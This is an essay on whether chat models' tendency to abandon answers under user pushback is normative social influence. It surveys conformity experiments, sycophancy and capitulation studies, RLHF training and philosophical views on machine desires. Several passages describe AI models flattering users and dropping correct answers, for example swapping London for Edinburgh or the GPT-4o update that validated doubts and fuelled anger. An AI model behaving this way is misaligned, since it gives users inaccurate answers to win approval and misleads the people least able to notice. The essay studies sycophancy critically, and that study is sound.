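# Does approval-seeking learned from human feedback count as normative social influence?

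## What normative social influence is, and how chat models learn from approval

Normative social influence is pressure to conform to other people's expectations, classically in order to win their acceptance or avoid their rejection. Social psychologists contrast it with informational social influence, in which a person takes what others say as evidence about what is true. The two can look identical from outside, because in both cases someone drops one answer and adopts another. Researchers now apply both terms to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, because these models also drop answers when people disagree with them.

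*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of the UK and the model answers London. The user says this is completely false but gives no reason. The model replies that the user is absolutely right, apologises for the oversight, and names Edinburgh.

A person who gave in to an objection over dinner would seem to be keeping the peace. We have some reason to suspect a similar cause when a chat model gives in, because part of its training rewarded answers that human raters like. But people who object are sometimes right, so the model may have treated the objection as evidence. To decide whether its yielding counts as normative influence, we need to be careful about what psychologists meant by the term.

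### Asch's lines

The vocabulary grew out of an experiment from the early 1950s that Asch (1956) describes in full in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and matched the line on one card with one of three lines on another. They called out their answers in turn over 18 trials. All but one of them worked for Asch. On 12 trials these accomplices agreed on a wrong line, off by at least three quarters of an inch, and the real subject, who sat second to last, heard nearly all of them before he spoke. Asch told the accomplices not to argue with the subject or feign surprise. Students who judged the lines alone got more than 99% right.

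*The power of social influence*, a later replication, reports that subjects in Asch's experiments followed the majority about 35% of the time on average. Only a quarter of his subjects stayed completely independent, according to *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*.

Asch distrusted "conformity" as an explanation. He argued that saying people yield because they conform only restates that they yield, and he expected "social influence" to cover a range of different processes, as "digestion" does. Some language model researchers also use "conformity" to describe behavior without explaining it. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, use it for measurable shifts in answers and make no claim about human-like thinking. In this sense, conformity is any shift of an answer toward the answer of others, whatever causes it.

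### Deutsch and Gerard's distinction

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard complained that psychologists had grouped several different things under "group" influence. They defined a normative social influence as "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", and an informational one as "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". The "other" could be a person, a group or oneself. In a footnote, they explained positive expectations as ones that lead to feelings of solidarity when met and alienation when not. It is disputed how much of a social motive this builds into the definition.

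The two influences usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can say something they don't believe because others expect it, or accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree with him.

To separate normative from informational influence, Deutsch and Gerard put 101 psychology students at New York University through versions of Asch's task. Each student made the 18 comparisons twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory. Across both rounds, the others agreed on a wrong answer 24 times, and Deutsch and Gerard counted how often the student made the same error.

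In the face-to-face situation, a student sat with three accomplices and everyone answered aloud. In the anonymous situation, partitions separated four real students, who answered by pressing buttons. Each believed he was Subject No. 3, and a hidden switchboard controlled the lights that supposedly showed him the others' choices. The group situation kept the partitions and buttons but added a group prize. The five groups with the fewest total errors, out of twenty, would win a pair of Broadway tickets for each member. In the commitment variations, students wrote down their own judgement before they saw anyone else's. They used an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, a signed sheet for the experimenter, or a Magic Pad, a toy slate that wipes clean when one lifts the plastic.

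| Situation | Students | Mean errors shared with the majority (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face, no commitment | 13 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous, no commitment | 13 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous group with a shared prize, no commitment | 15 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own judgement on a Magic Pad | 11 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own judgement on an unsigned sheet | 11 | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, own judgement on a signed sheet | 13 | 1.38 |

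Hiding the students from one another reduced errors by only about one in six. Deutsch and Gerard thought the reduction was small partly because of their own procedure, since their questionnaires showed that many students had not realized their answers were anonymous.

The prize had a much larger effect. Errors more than doubled, although answers were as anonymous as before. Seven of the fifteen students in this condition mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others, and nobody in the other conditions did. The result seems odd at first, because the prize rewarded accuracy and a student who copied a wrong answer lost the group a point. The prize could also have increased errors by making the others seem like more careful judges, whose answers were therefore better evidence. Deutsch and Gerard respond in a footnote that the students had no experience of one another, and that people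 in both conditions clearly had reason to answer correctly. The students' mentions of obligation support their case, though fifteen students is a small sample.

Commitment, by contrast, reduced conformity. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to a competing normative pressure, the expectation that people stand by their word, which comes partly from others and partly from oneself. The students who wrote on Magic Pads had only their own expectations to meet, and they still followed the majority less than students who wrote nothing.

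Students still made an average of 5.92 errors with nobody watching and no prize at stake, while Asch's subjects who judged alone averaged well under one. If the wish to meet expectations had little effect on these students, the obvious candidate is information, since three other people disagreeing is a reason to doubt one's own judgment. Deutsch and Gerard compare the case to a measuring instrument. Someone looking at an optical illusion may change their mind about a length after learning that a trusted instrument gives a different one, without any wish to please the instrument. Because the anonymity was imperfect, some of the 5.92 errors may still have had a normative cause, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the errors due to informational influence.

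Yielding on an easy question does not by itself show a normative cause, in people or in models. Deutsch and Gerard held that non-normative influence could explain most of the earlier findings. *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias*, a much later experimental study, also suggests that the available information explains most of the conformity in Asch's task. Popular accounts often take nearly the opposite view, presenting Asch's result as the pure case of normative influence because the right answer was obvious.

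### The marks of normative influence

To find the cause, experimenters change the situation and watch whether the yielding changes with it. Normative influence should have these marks:

- It grows when others can see the answer.
- It grows when others will judge the person by the answer.
- It grows when the relationship will continue.
- It does not depend on the others having any evidence.
- It can change what a person says without changing what the person believes.

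*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies the ideas of visibility, judgement and a continuing relationship from research on people to language models. All three make it riskier to disagree. Someone who disagrees has little to lose if nobody can identify them or nobody will meet them again.

Independence from evidence is harder to test, because another person's opinion nearly always provides some evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) examines trials in which a model's private information and the public information cancel out, so that accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, and checks which one the model still favours. In an investment task, the models chose the option that their private information supported. In a legal task with more uncertainty, they leaned toward the option that the public information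 supported, which is a preliminary sign of something like normative influence.

Deutsch and Gerard expected uncertainty to strengthen both normative and informational influence, and their students did make slightly more errors when judging the lines from memory than with the lines in view (2.60 per series against 2.20). More yielding on harder questions therefore doesn't show which kind of influence caused it.

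Psychologists call it compliance when a person agrees in public but keeps their own view, and acceptance when the person's view changes too. Compliance is good evidence of a normative cause, because someone who had taken the others' view as evidence would have come to believe it. Acceptance does not rule out a normative cause, because a person may start by wanting to fit in and end up convinced. *Majority rules*, a review of how people use the opinions of others, concentrates on experiments with private answers because its subject is informational influence, and privacy makes normative influence less likely.

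### Sycophancy and capitulation

Research on language models uses its own terms, which mostly describe behaviour and leave its cause open. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It need not involve a factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: a cue from the user that invites alignment, a response that moves toward the cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgement or proper correction, so warmth alone does not qualify. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists the forms sycophancy takes in a reply, including leaving out an awkward concern, matching the user's level of confidence, and reversing a sound position when the user pushes back without new information or argument.

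The London exchange is an example of reversal under pushback, usually called capitulation, which means giving up an answer already stated after someone objects to it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that capitulation matters because the user who doubts a correct answer is the one least equipped to notice that the retraction is wrong.

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, turns this into two rates. Let v₁ be the model's first verdict on an item, v₂ its verdict after the follow-up, y the truth and N the number of trials. Then:

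- capitulation rate = (trials with v₂ ≠ v₁) / N
- sycophantic capitulation rate = (trials with v₁ = y and v₂ ≠ y) / N

Jittham asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Asking "Are you sure?" changed the verdict in 4% to 11% of trials. A flat contradiction changed it in 15.5% to 34% of trials, and in 13% to 27.5% the model abandoned a correct verdict. These percentages are of all trials, including those where the model was wrong from the start, so the share of correct verdicts lost is higher. But the task is very hard. DeepSeek V3, which gave way most often, had scored 51.5% on its own, where guessing would score 50%, so it was giving up little more than guesses, which is not a serious failure.

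Other models and questions give quite different rates. Alnasser and colleagues put 2,310 scripted challenges, across facts, explanations and advice, to each of 14 models. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and substituted a different one in 1.5%, so a full swap like London for Edinburgh is rare. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small, 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Apologies are a poor guide to whether a model gave way, since a third of the replies contained one and the model kept its claim in 59% of those.

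Capitulation also differs from what Asch's subjects did, because they heard the majority before answering, whereas a chat model has already answered when the user objects. That makes the model more like Deutsch and Gerard's students with the signed sheets, who hardly yielded at all. The comparison is loose, since those students faced three fellow students rather than one user, and judged lines rather than hotel reviews. Still, it suggests that whatever makes people stick to an answer they have given is weak in at least some models.

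### How developers train a chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model continues text but has no settled habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continuing with fragments about internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. No rater has yet approved or disapproved of anything the model wrote, but the text it learned from comes from people and includes examples of them agreeing, deferring and backing down.

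The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next piece of text, but now from selected prompts paired with good responses, until it answers questions instead of continuing them. Human judgement shapes the model indirectly at this stage, through the choice of examples.

Preference training is where approval enters directly. In the standard version it has three steps:

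1. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, and by how much.
2. A reward model, usually a further-trained copy of the language model itself, learns from these comparisons to score how much people would like any given response.
3. The language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

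Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert notes that the preferred response only has to look better than the one it is compared with, even if it is incorrect. He counts sycophancy among the biases that can pass from rater data into the finished model. He also mentions an open question about whether the person who writes a prompt should rate the replies. A rater who has just stated an opinion may be rating partly on whether the model shared it.

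Ordinary users supply approval too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "do users like them" among the things the company's reward signals take into account, along with correctness, helpfulness and safety. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT whose training had included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Because OpenAI made these changes at the same time, it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the clicks alone contributed.

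Human approval is only one part of later training, so it may not explain all of a model's behavior. Developers now use AI feedback in place of some human ratings, and they also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

The timing also differs. Asch's subject answered in front of his audience, whereas a chat model's raters judged its responses during training. The user who objects is usually someone else, and their reaction does not retrain the model during the conversation. Past approval affects people too. Deutsch and Gerard supposed that a person who stands by their own judgement may do so because self-reliance once won approval from their parents.

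### A counterpart of wanting to fit in

One view holds that this history gives models a counterpart of the wish to fit in. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that agreement often gets higher preference scores than disagreement, so training gradually makes agreeability a latent objective of the model. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that models may pick up the human conformity effect by imitation, along with other human biases, and that preference training may add deference to users. The opposing view is that normative influence requires social motives, which models lack. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that a sycophant, in every historical sense of the word, acts for a purpose, while language models have no interests, social goals or desire for favour. They would call the behaviour complacency, a tendency to let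 the user's claims stand that results from training and requires no motive. They object to the word "sycophancy", but their argument applies even more strongly to normative influence, which textbooks define by the wish to be liked and accepted.

The two camps largely agree about the training but disagree about what it produced inside the model. A reward for agreement does not show that the model now pursues approval, because a simple habit of agreeing would have earned the same scores. But Germani and Spitale assert more than they demonstrate that the model has no social aim, and a model without human motives might still have some internal state that serves the same function.

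## Deciding whether the label requires a social motive

Whether a state like that would be enough depends on how much we ask of the word "normative". There are three standards we could hold a model to:

- Under the behavioural standard, influence is normative if conduct changes with social conditions as it does in people under normative influence.
- Under the functional standard, influence is normative if an internal state does the work that a wish for acceptance does in people, felt or not.
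- Under the motive standard, influence is normative only if the one who conforms really wants to be accepted.

The same capitulation can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a tester runs many repeats of the exchange in which the model gave up London for Edinburgh, never giving a reason for the objection. Suppose also that the model gives way 40% of the time when the prompt mentions that the user will rate the conversation, and 10% of the time when it mentions that nobody will read the reply. This meets the behavioural standard, because the model yields more often when someone will judge the answer, while the evidence about capital cities stays the same.

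The tester could then add a user who says he gives top marks to assistants that stick to their answers. A person who wanted this user's acceptance would stop yielding. If the model still yields and says Edinburgh, the mention of a rating probably just triggers a reversal, without any internal state that functions as a wish for acceptance. Its yielding would then fail the functional standard. A different model might stick to its answer with this user and yield to others because an internal state tracks what each user will like. That model would pass the functional standard, but it could still fail the motive standard if wanting acceptance requires a subject to whom acceptance matters.

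### What the 1955 definition asks for

Deutsch and Gerard defined normative influence by expectations, and their definition has no word for wanting. Any motive it includes must come from the word "positive". In a footnote, they explain positive expectations as those "whose fulfillment by another leads to or reinforces positive rather than negative feelings", without specifying whose feelings these are.

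The grammar of the definition suggests that the positive feelings belong to the person who holds the expectation. If I expect a friend to back me up in an argument, the friend is the "another" who fulfils the expectation, and I am the one who feels good about it. On this reading, the definition doesn't require the one who conforms to have any particular inner life. A user who expects agreement, enjoys getting it and feels alienated by contradiction has a positive expectation as defined. A model that yields to that expectation is then under normative influence, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.

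But the feelings could also belong to the person who conforms. The footnote contrasts solidarity with alienation, words that describe a relationship more naturally than one person's private satisfaction. Deutsch and Gerard also discuss people's expectations of themselves, where success brings self-esteem or self-approval and failure brings anxiety or guilt. The conformer certainly has the feelings in that case, but also holds the expectations, so it doesn't settle the general case.

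The first reading fits the sentence better, but the second explains more about why an expectation would influence anyone. Knowing that my agreement would please you gives me no reason to agree unless I care about pleasing you or about what you will do next. Deutsch and Gerard named such motives outside the definition. They wrote that even people who don't form a group may have some motivation to conform, for example to ingratiate themselves or to avoid ridicule, and elsewhere they added fear of a negative evaluation and a sense of obligation.

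These are examples, and not all of them involve a wish to be liked. The students who played for theatre tickets spoke of obligation, and a person can feel obliged to teammates whose opinion of him he doesn't care about. Deutsch and Gerard also counted the influence on students who stuck to what they had written on a Magic Pad as normative, though those students did not stand to be accepted or rejected for it.

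The paper comes closest to describing a chat model's situation in its remark that self-reliance may once have won parents' approval. The influence still counts as normative even if the parents are long gone. However, the paper describes this history as one of "need satisfaction", which assumes that the child needed the approval. In preference training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights after a high score, and it is far from obvious that this satisfies any need.

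The textbook definition, conforming in order to be liked and accepted, is narrower because "in order to" makes the aim part of the meaning. Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, cite the 1955 paper for a similar definition, "social approval". Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, use the term more broadly, for any move towards other people's beliefs for reasons unrelated to accuracy, whether or not acceptance is one of them. This seems too broad, because taken literally it would cover a model that repeats whichever city the user named last.

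Someone who insists on a wish for acceptance therefore has the textbooks on their side, but not the wording that introduced the term.

### The objection that a model has nothing to gain

The debate over the word "sycophancy" offers the clearest case for requiring a motive. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the word to ancient Athens, where it described people who made false accusations for personal advantage. They argue that calculated insincerity for gain assumes human agency and motivation. They recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for research that looks only at a model's replies. At least one research team had already replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" when revising a paper in 2024.

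Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, compare models with human flatterers. An employee who flatters a supervisor acts within a hierarchy they both understand. He learns over repeated meetings what the supervisor likes, steers the conversation towards subjects that invite praise, and hopes for a promotion. A model has no rank, no career and no self-interest in the ordinary sense. It mostly agrees with views the user has already stated. Du and colleagues attribute this agreement to training data, training objectives and design choices.

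Together, these points make a strong objection to calling it normative influence when a model yields to a user. Saying that someone conforms in order to be accepted explains the behaviour by an aim, and only someone to whom acceptance matters can have that aim. A person who is excluded can lose friends, work or safety, whereas a model loses nothing when an annoyed user closes the window. If training rewarded agreement, that already explains why the model agrees, and a wish for acceptance would add nothing to the explanation.

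The last step is the weakest, because how a disposition arose doesn't settle what it now consists of. Evolution and upbringing explain why people want acceptance, but people still want it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes holds that human norm-following is also a product of reinforcement. According to the summary of her account in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023), people act in ways likely to win approval because others react well to behaviour they like and badly to behaviour they don't, and people come to internalise these reactions. If Heyes is right, learning from approval can't rule out a social motive in a model, since people learned the same way, though it doesn't follow that a model has internalised anything.

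Parts of the objection also apply more to sycophancy than to normative influence. Normative influence has never required calculation or insincerity; for instance, the students who felt an obligation to their group were not scheming.

Other parts are claims about behaviour that experiments can check. Du and colleagues say that models apply the same statistical tendencies to everyone and do not adjust their deference to suit the relationship, as an employee does. If a model yielded more to a user who will rate it or interact with it again, this contrast with employees would shrink. The model would still have no career or needs, but that matters only under the motive standard.

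Batzner and colleagues propose that researchers who want to claim that a model is sycophantic should measure how people perceive its replies. None of the studies they reviewed had done this. Such measurements would be useful for other reasons, but they don't answer Batzner and colleagues' own objection. A customer can feel flattered by a form letter, so a person's feeling flattered by a reply doesn't show whether the model had a motive.

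A more radical version of the objection starts from language. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words need certain intentions behind them to mean anything, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right ones. This argument would rule out normative influence in models, but it would also rule out conformity of any kind, because if the model's "London" was not an answer, the model had no answer to give up. It would rule out informational influence too, since Deutsch and Gerard defined that as accepting something as evidence, and "accepting" is as much a mental term as "wanting". Anyone who says that a model treated an objection as evidence, but refuses on principle to say that it sought approval, has to argue for the difference. They may be able to, since a system could represent facts without having aims.

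### Desires without a human mind

Several philosophers deny that wanting something requires a human inner life. Functionalists hold that a desire is any state that plays a certain causal role. A desire for coffee, for example, arises in certain circumstances and combines with a belief about where the coffee is to make a person go there. If this is all a desire is, then the motive standard is just a demanding version of the functional one, and we find out whether a model meets it by studying how the model works.

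For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. This view, a form of interpretivism, doesn't require the system to be conscious or to have a particular part that corresponds to the desire.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers treats the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief exactly as interpretivists define a belief, but he stipulates this definition and does not offer it as a theory of what belief is. A model would then have a quasi-desire for approval if we could interpret its behaviour as wanting approval, even if we still disagreed about whether it really wants anything.

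An obvious worry is that this counts too many things as having desires. Congdon's own example is that Claude seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. ELIZA, a 1960s program that used simple rules to turn people's statements back into questions, behaved a little as if it wanted them to keep talking. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* argues against interpretivism on the grounds that it ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems.

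A more practical difficulty is that the London exchange supports more than one interpretation. The model may quasi-desire the user's approval, or it may have no such desire and quasi-believe that a user who objects so firmly must know something. Both fit a single reversal equally well. To prefer the first, we would have to show that it predicts the model's behaviour across many situations better than the second does, and better than a plain habit of agreeing. So we still need experiments under interpretivism, but their results could count as evidence of a motive, which the objection seemed to rule out in advance.

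For this to work, the behaviour also has to be stable. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for having internal representations. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires also require. If a model seeks the user's approval under one wording and ignores it under a trivially different one, it would be hard to describe the model as wanting approval, or even as "quasi-wanting" it.

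Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. The raters never dealt with that entity, and its relationship with the user may last ten minutes. If it has a quasi-desire for acceptance, that would have to be for acceptance by this user in this conversation. Past raters would have shaped the quasi-desire but could no longer satisfy it.

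### Small children and other apes

Psychologists who study children and animals use the term "normative" even though they can't ask their subjects about their motives, or can't rely on the answers. If behavioural evidence is enough to apply the term to a two-year-old, it may seem enough to apply it to a model.

Haun and Tomasello adapted Asch's procedure for four-year-olds. Four children sat in separate booths with picture books and said whether an animal was the daddy, the mummy or the baby of the animal family on the facing page. One child's book secretly differed from the others on 12 of 18 trials, and that child always answered last. On 37.5% of those trials, the children with the different book gave the majority's answer, which was wrong according to their own book. They almost always answered correctly when the books matched.

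In a second experiment with 18 new groups, a lamp signaled whether the child should answer aloud or point silently so that only the experimenter could see. Children followed the majority on 31.5% of conflicting trials when they spoke and on 9.3% when they pointed. They had heard the same wrong answers in both cases, so Haun and Tomasello concluded that the children conformed mainly for social reasons.

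This is good behavioural evidence, but some of the gap could come from echoing rather than from the audience. A child who spoke could repeat a word that three others had just said, whereas a child who pointed had to look at the page and find an animal.

Earlier research suggests that children don't strategically manage what others think of them, or even understand the idea, until they are about eight. Haun and Tomasello therefore suggest, more modestly, that the children in their study remember that standing alone leads to conflict and that saying what everybody says avoids it. They still call the behaviour social conformity. A critic would allow that a chat model also has a disposition learned from past consequences, so the children's case is much closer to the model's than the textbook definition suggests.

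Haun, Rekers and Tomasello (2014), in *Children Conform to the Behavior of Peers*, tested younger children, aged two, as well as chimpanzees and orangutans. Each learned to drop a ball into one of three coloured sections of a box to get a treat, then watched three peers get treats from a different section. On the next try, 12 of 18 children switched to the peers' section, compared with 2 of 12 chimpanzees and 2 of 12 orangutans. In a follow-up with 72 children, the peers either stayed to watch or left the room, and the children switched more when the peers stayed.

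However, the audience had only a small effect. On the first try, 25 of 36 children switched with the peers present and 22 of 36 with the peers gone, so the difference came mostly from the later tries. One peer also had as much influence as three. Haun and colleagues claim only that social motives were part of the cause, which is about as much as these results support.

In animal research, "normative conformity" has mostly been a proposed term. Claidière and Whiten (2012), in *Integrating the Study of Conformity and Culture in Humans and Nonhuman Animals*, suggested that distinguishing informational from normative conformity could resolve disputes in a field that had made little use of the distinction. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* (2015) reported no good evidence of normative conformity in any animal, and no known study comparing private with social settings in non-human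 primates. Researchers have reported conformity of some kind in sticklebacks, great tits, vervet monkeys and chimpanzees, but according to *Chimpanzees prioritise social information over pre-existing behaviours in a group context* (2018), critics have argued that all of these reports leave other explanations open.

The comparison helps the case for models less than it first appears to. Scientists test whether a chimpanzee behaves differently in company without first requiring proof that it can want acceptance, but they treat the result as evidence of a motive, not as a substitute for one. Haun and colleagues define normative conformists as those who follow the majority because of the social benefits, and they use the audience effect to detect this motive. For children, the inference has a lot of other support, since they have human brains and grow into adults who can tell us that they hate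 being left out. A model has no such support, and because it learned from human writing, it might only be imitating someone who fears disapproval.

Some biologists define normative conformity without reference to motive. *Conformity in mate choice* (2022) counts conformity as normative when the population rewards those who follow the norm or punishes those who don't. A chat model whose raters rewarded agreement would meet this definition almost automatically. But the definition concerns why a disposition to conform is advantageous and doesn't address what happens when an individual conforms. *Human and nonhuman norms* likewise describes conformity to norms without assumptions about motives or mechanisms, and its examples include ant queens laying eggs while workers don't. A sense of "normative" broad enough to include ants can also include chat models, but we would learn little about either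 from that.

*Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012) takes an intermediate position. It infers that adults who copied pointless steps in a task were showing normative conformity, based on three signs: the copying stopped outside the experiment, followed unreliable information, and favoured the most common behaviour even when that wasn't the best. It suggests that these adults were trying, perhaps unconsciously, to make a good impression. But the last two signs would also appear in people who simply copy what they see.

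### Conforming without a social reward

Many neuroscientists have held that agreeing with others is rewarding in the same way as food or money, and that this is why people conform when they have nothing to learn from it. *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026) tested this explanation against another, that people simply tend to repeat choices they have seen others make.

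In two studies, 359 people gambled online in groups of three. On each trial, everyone chose between the same two abstract shapes, then saw what the others had chosen and what both shapes had paid. The smaller payoff dropped to zero. Both shapes' payoffs came from the same distribution, so the others' choices contained no useful information, and staying with a shape cost nothing in the long run. But in the first study, people were somewhere between 1 and 15 percentage points more likely to stay with a shape that had just lost them money if both other players had picked it than if neither had.

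Mauter and Liljeholm wrote each explanation as a rule for updating V, the value a person places on a shape. Let m be the money the shape has just paid, c the number of other players who went the same way (0, 1 or 2), and α the speed of learning. Then:

- social reward: V ← V + α(m + γc − V)
- copying: V ← V + α(m − Vₘ) + β(c − V꜀)

In the social reward rule, agreement is part of the payoff, and γ sets how much money agreement is worth. The copying rule keeps separate running estimates for money (Vₘ) and other people's choices (V꜀), and β sets how strongly people lean towards what others chose. The copying rule fitted the choices better in both studies. Mauter and Liljeholm also tried a combined rule, but for 89 of 119 people in the first study and 190 of 240 in the second, the improvement from adding social reward was too small to justify the extra parameter.

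The two explanations also differ about which screen colours people should come to like, a preference no one had a reason to copy. The screen showed one colour when a person won in agreement with both others, another when they won alone, and so on for the other outcomes. If agreement were rewarding, people should have come to like the colours that went with it. In the first study, they came to like the colours that went with winning money, but agreement made no detectable difference. In the second study, half the people played for charity, which might have increased social pressure, but this did not reveal a reward for agreement either.

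The evidence against social reward is weaker than the evidence for copying. Even money had only a small effect on how much people liked the colours, so a somewhat weaker social reward could easily have gone undetected. The players were strangers who couldn't reproach one another. Mauter and Liljeholm accept that reward may matter where people face ostracism or harassment, and those are the cases most people have in mind when they talk about peer pressure. A person might also conform to avoid trouble without enjoying it.

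Still, the result is awkward for a definition that requires a wish for approval. Mauter and Liljeholm call the behavior they observed normative conformity because it had no informational value. If copying caused it, then either normative conformity doesn't always involve a wish for approval, even in people, or we keep that wish in the definition and the behavior was neither informational nor normative conformity. In both cases, ruling out information is not enough to establish a social motive. This is especially true of language models, which learn by predicting text and might repeat what they have just read for reasons unrelated to approval.

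The 1955 wording draws the line better, by whether the influence came from another person's expectations. It is doubtful that anyone in the gambling task expected anything of anyone, so copying there doesn't meet the definition. The students' sense of obligation does, even without any wish to be liked. This comes closest to the functional standard. The person conforming must be responding to what somebody expects, not just to what somebody said, but the definition leaves open whether the response includes a felt desire.

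### What separate mechanisms would look like

Mahmoodi and colleagues looked for this kind of difference within people. Sixty participants, 20 of them in a brain scanner, tried to mark where the first of a rapid series of dots had appeared, and rated their confidence. They then saw a partner's estimate. On half the trials they could revise their own answer, and on the other half they watched the partner revise. Some partners revised their answers a long way towards the participant's, and others barely changed theirs. Participants believed two of their partners were people and two were computers, but a program generated the responses of all four.

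Participants revised their answers more when they were less confident, whether or not they thought their partner was human, and this is the informational part of the influence. They also revised more after a partner had just moved towards their answer, but only if they thought the partner was human. Greater trust in the accommodating partners' accuracy doesn't seem to explain this second effect, because participants rated them no more accurate than the stubborn ones. Mahmoodi and colleagues call the effect normative, but they measured reciprocity, or returning a favour, and they acknowledge that acceptance is a different social concern.

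In the scans, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in changes of mind, followed the participant's confidence with both kinds of partner. With human partners alone, it also reflected how confidence combined with the partner's earlier willingness to move. Two regions associated with thinking about other minds responded to how far a human partner had moved. One of them, the temporoparietal junction, was most strongly coupled with the cingulate region when confidence was low and the partner had moved a lot. The two influences therefore have partly different sources but converge in the cingulate region. They are less separate than the paper's title suggests, and the evidence for their separation comes from 20 people and from regions chosen beforehand. A whole-brain search found no area that followed the partner's willingness to move.

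Mahmoodi and colleagues write that normative influence should by definition not arise between people and computers. Deutsch and Gerard came close to this view, writing that a computing machine's influence could hardly be called normative "except in the most indirect sense". But both were writing about why a person yields to a machine. Mahmoodi and colleagues did program one computer partner in the dot task to move a long way towards participants' answers, but they did so to see how people would respond. Neither paper addresses whether a machine's own yielding could be normative, so neither contains an argument for excluding it.

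The study is more useful as an example of what could satisfy the functional standard. It links the brain's tracking of how far a partner has accommodated a person to changes in how far that person yields, and the effect disappears when the partner is a computer. A comparable finding in a language model would be an internal signal that tracks how the user will react to a reply, makes the model more likely to back down when disagreement would displease the user, and loses its effect when there is nobody to please. Researchers could look for such a signal without first deciding whether the model wants to be liked.

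## Checking whether human raters reward agreement

A chat model can have learned approval-seeking from human feedback only if raters favoured replies that agreed with the user and training passed that preference on to the model. We can't take either for granted. A rater may well prefer a correction, which is often more useful, and a slight preference for agreement might have little effect on the finished model.

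### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowdworkers marked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then gave each feature a weight, chosen so that the features together predicted the rater's choice:

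P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The feature's weight is αᵢ, and the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the total into a probability.

The analysis predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so a reply that agreed with the user would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. The analysis relies on GPT-4's labels, and if a user was right but the labels didn't reflect that, it would attribute to agreement a choice that the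 rater made on accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected the misconception and explained why, and a polished reply that agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. Because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconception, the false reply could not flatter them. They also could not look anything up, so when they chose the false reply, it had probably convinced them. A model trained on such choices would learn to agree with users even though no rater wanted agreement for its own sake.

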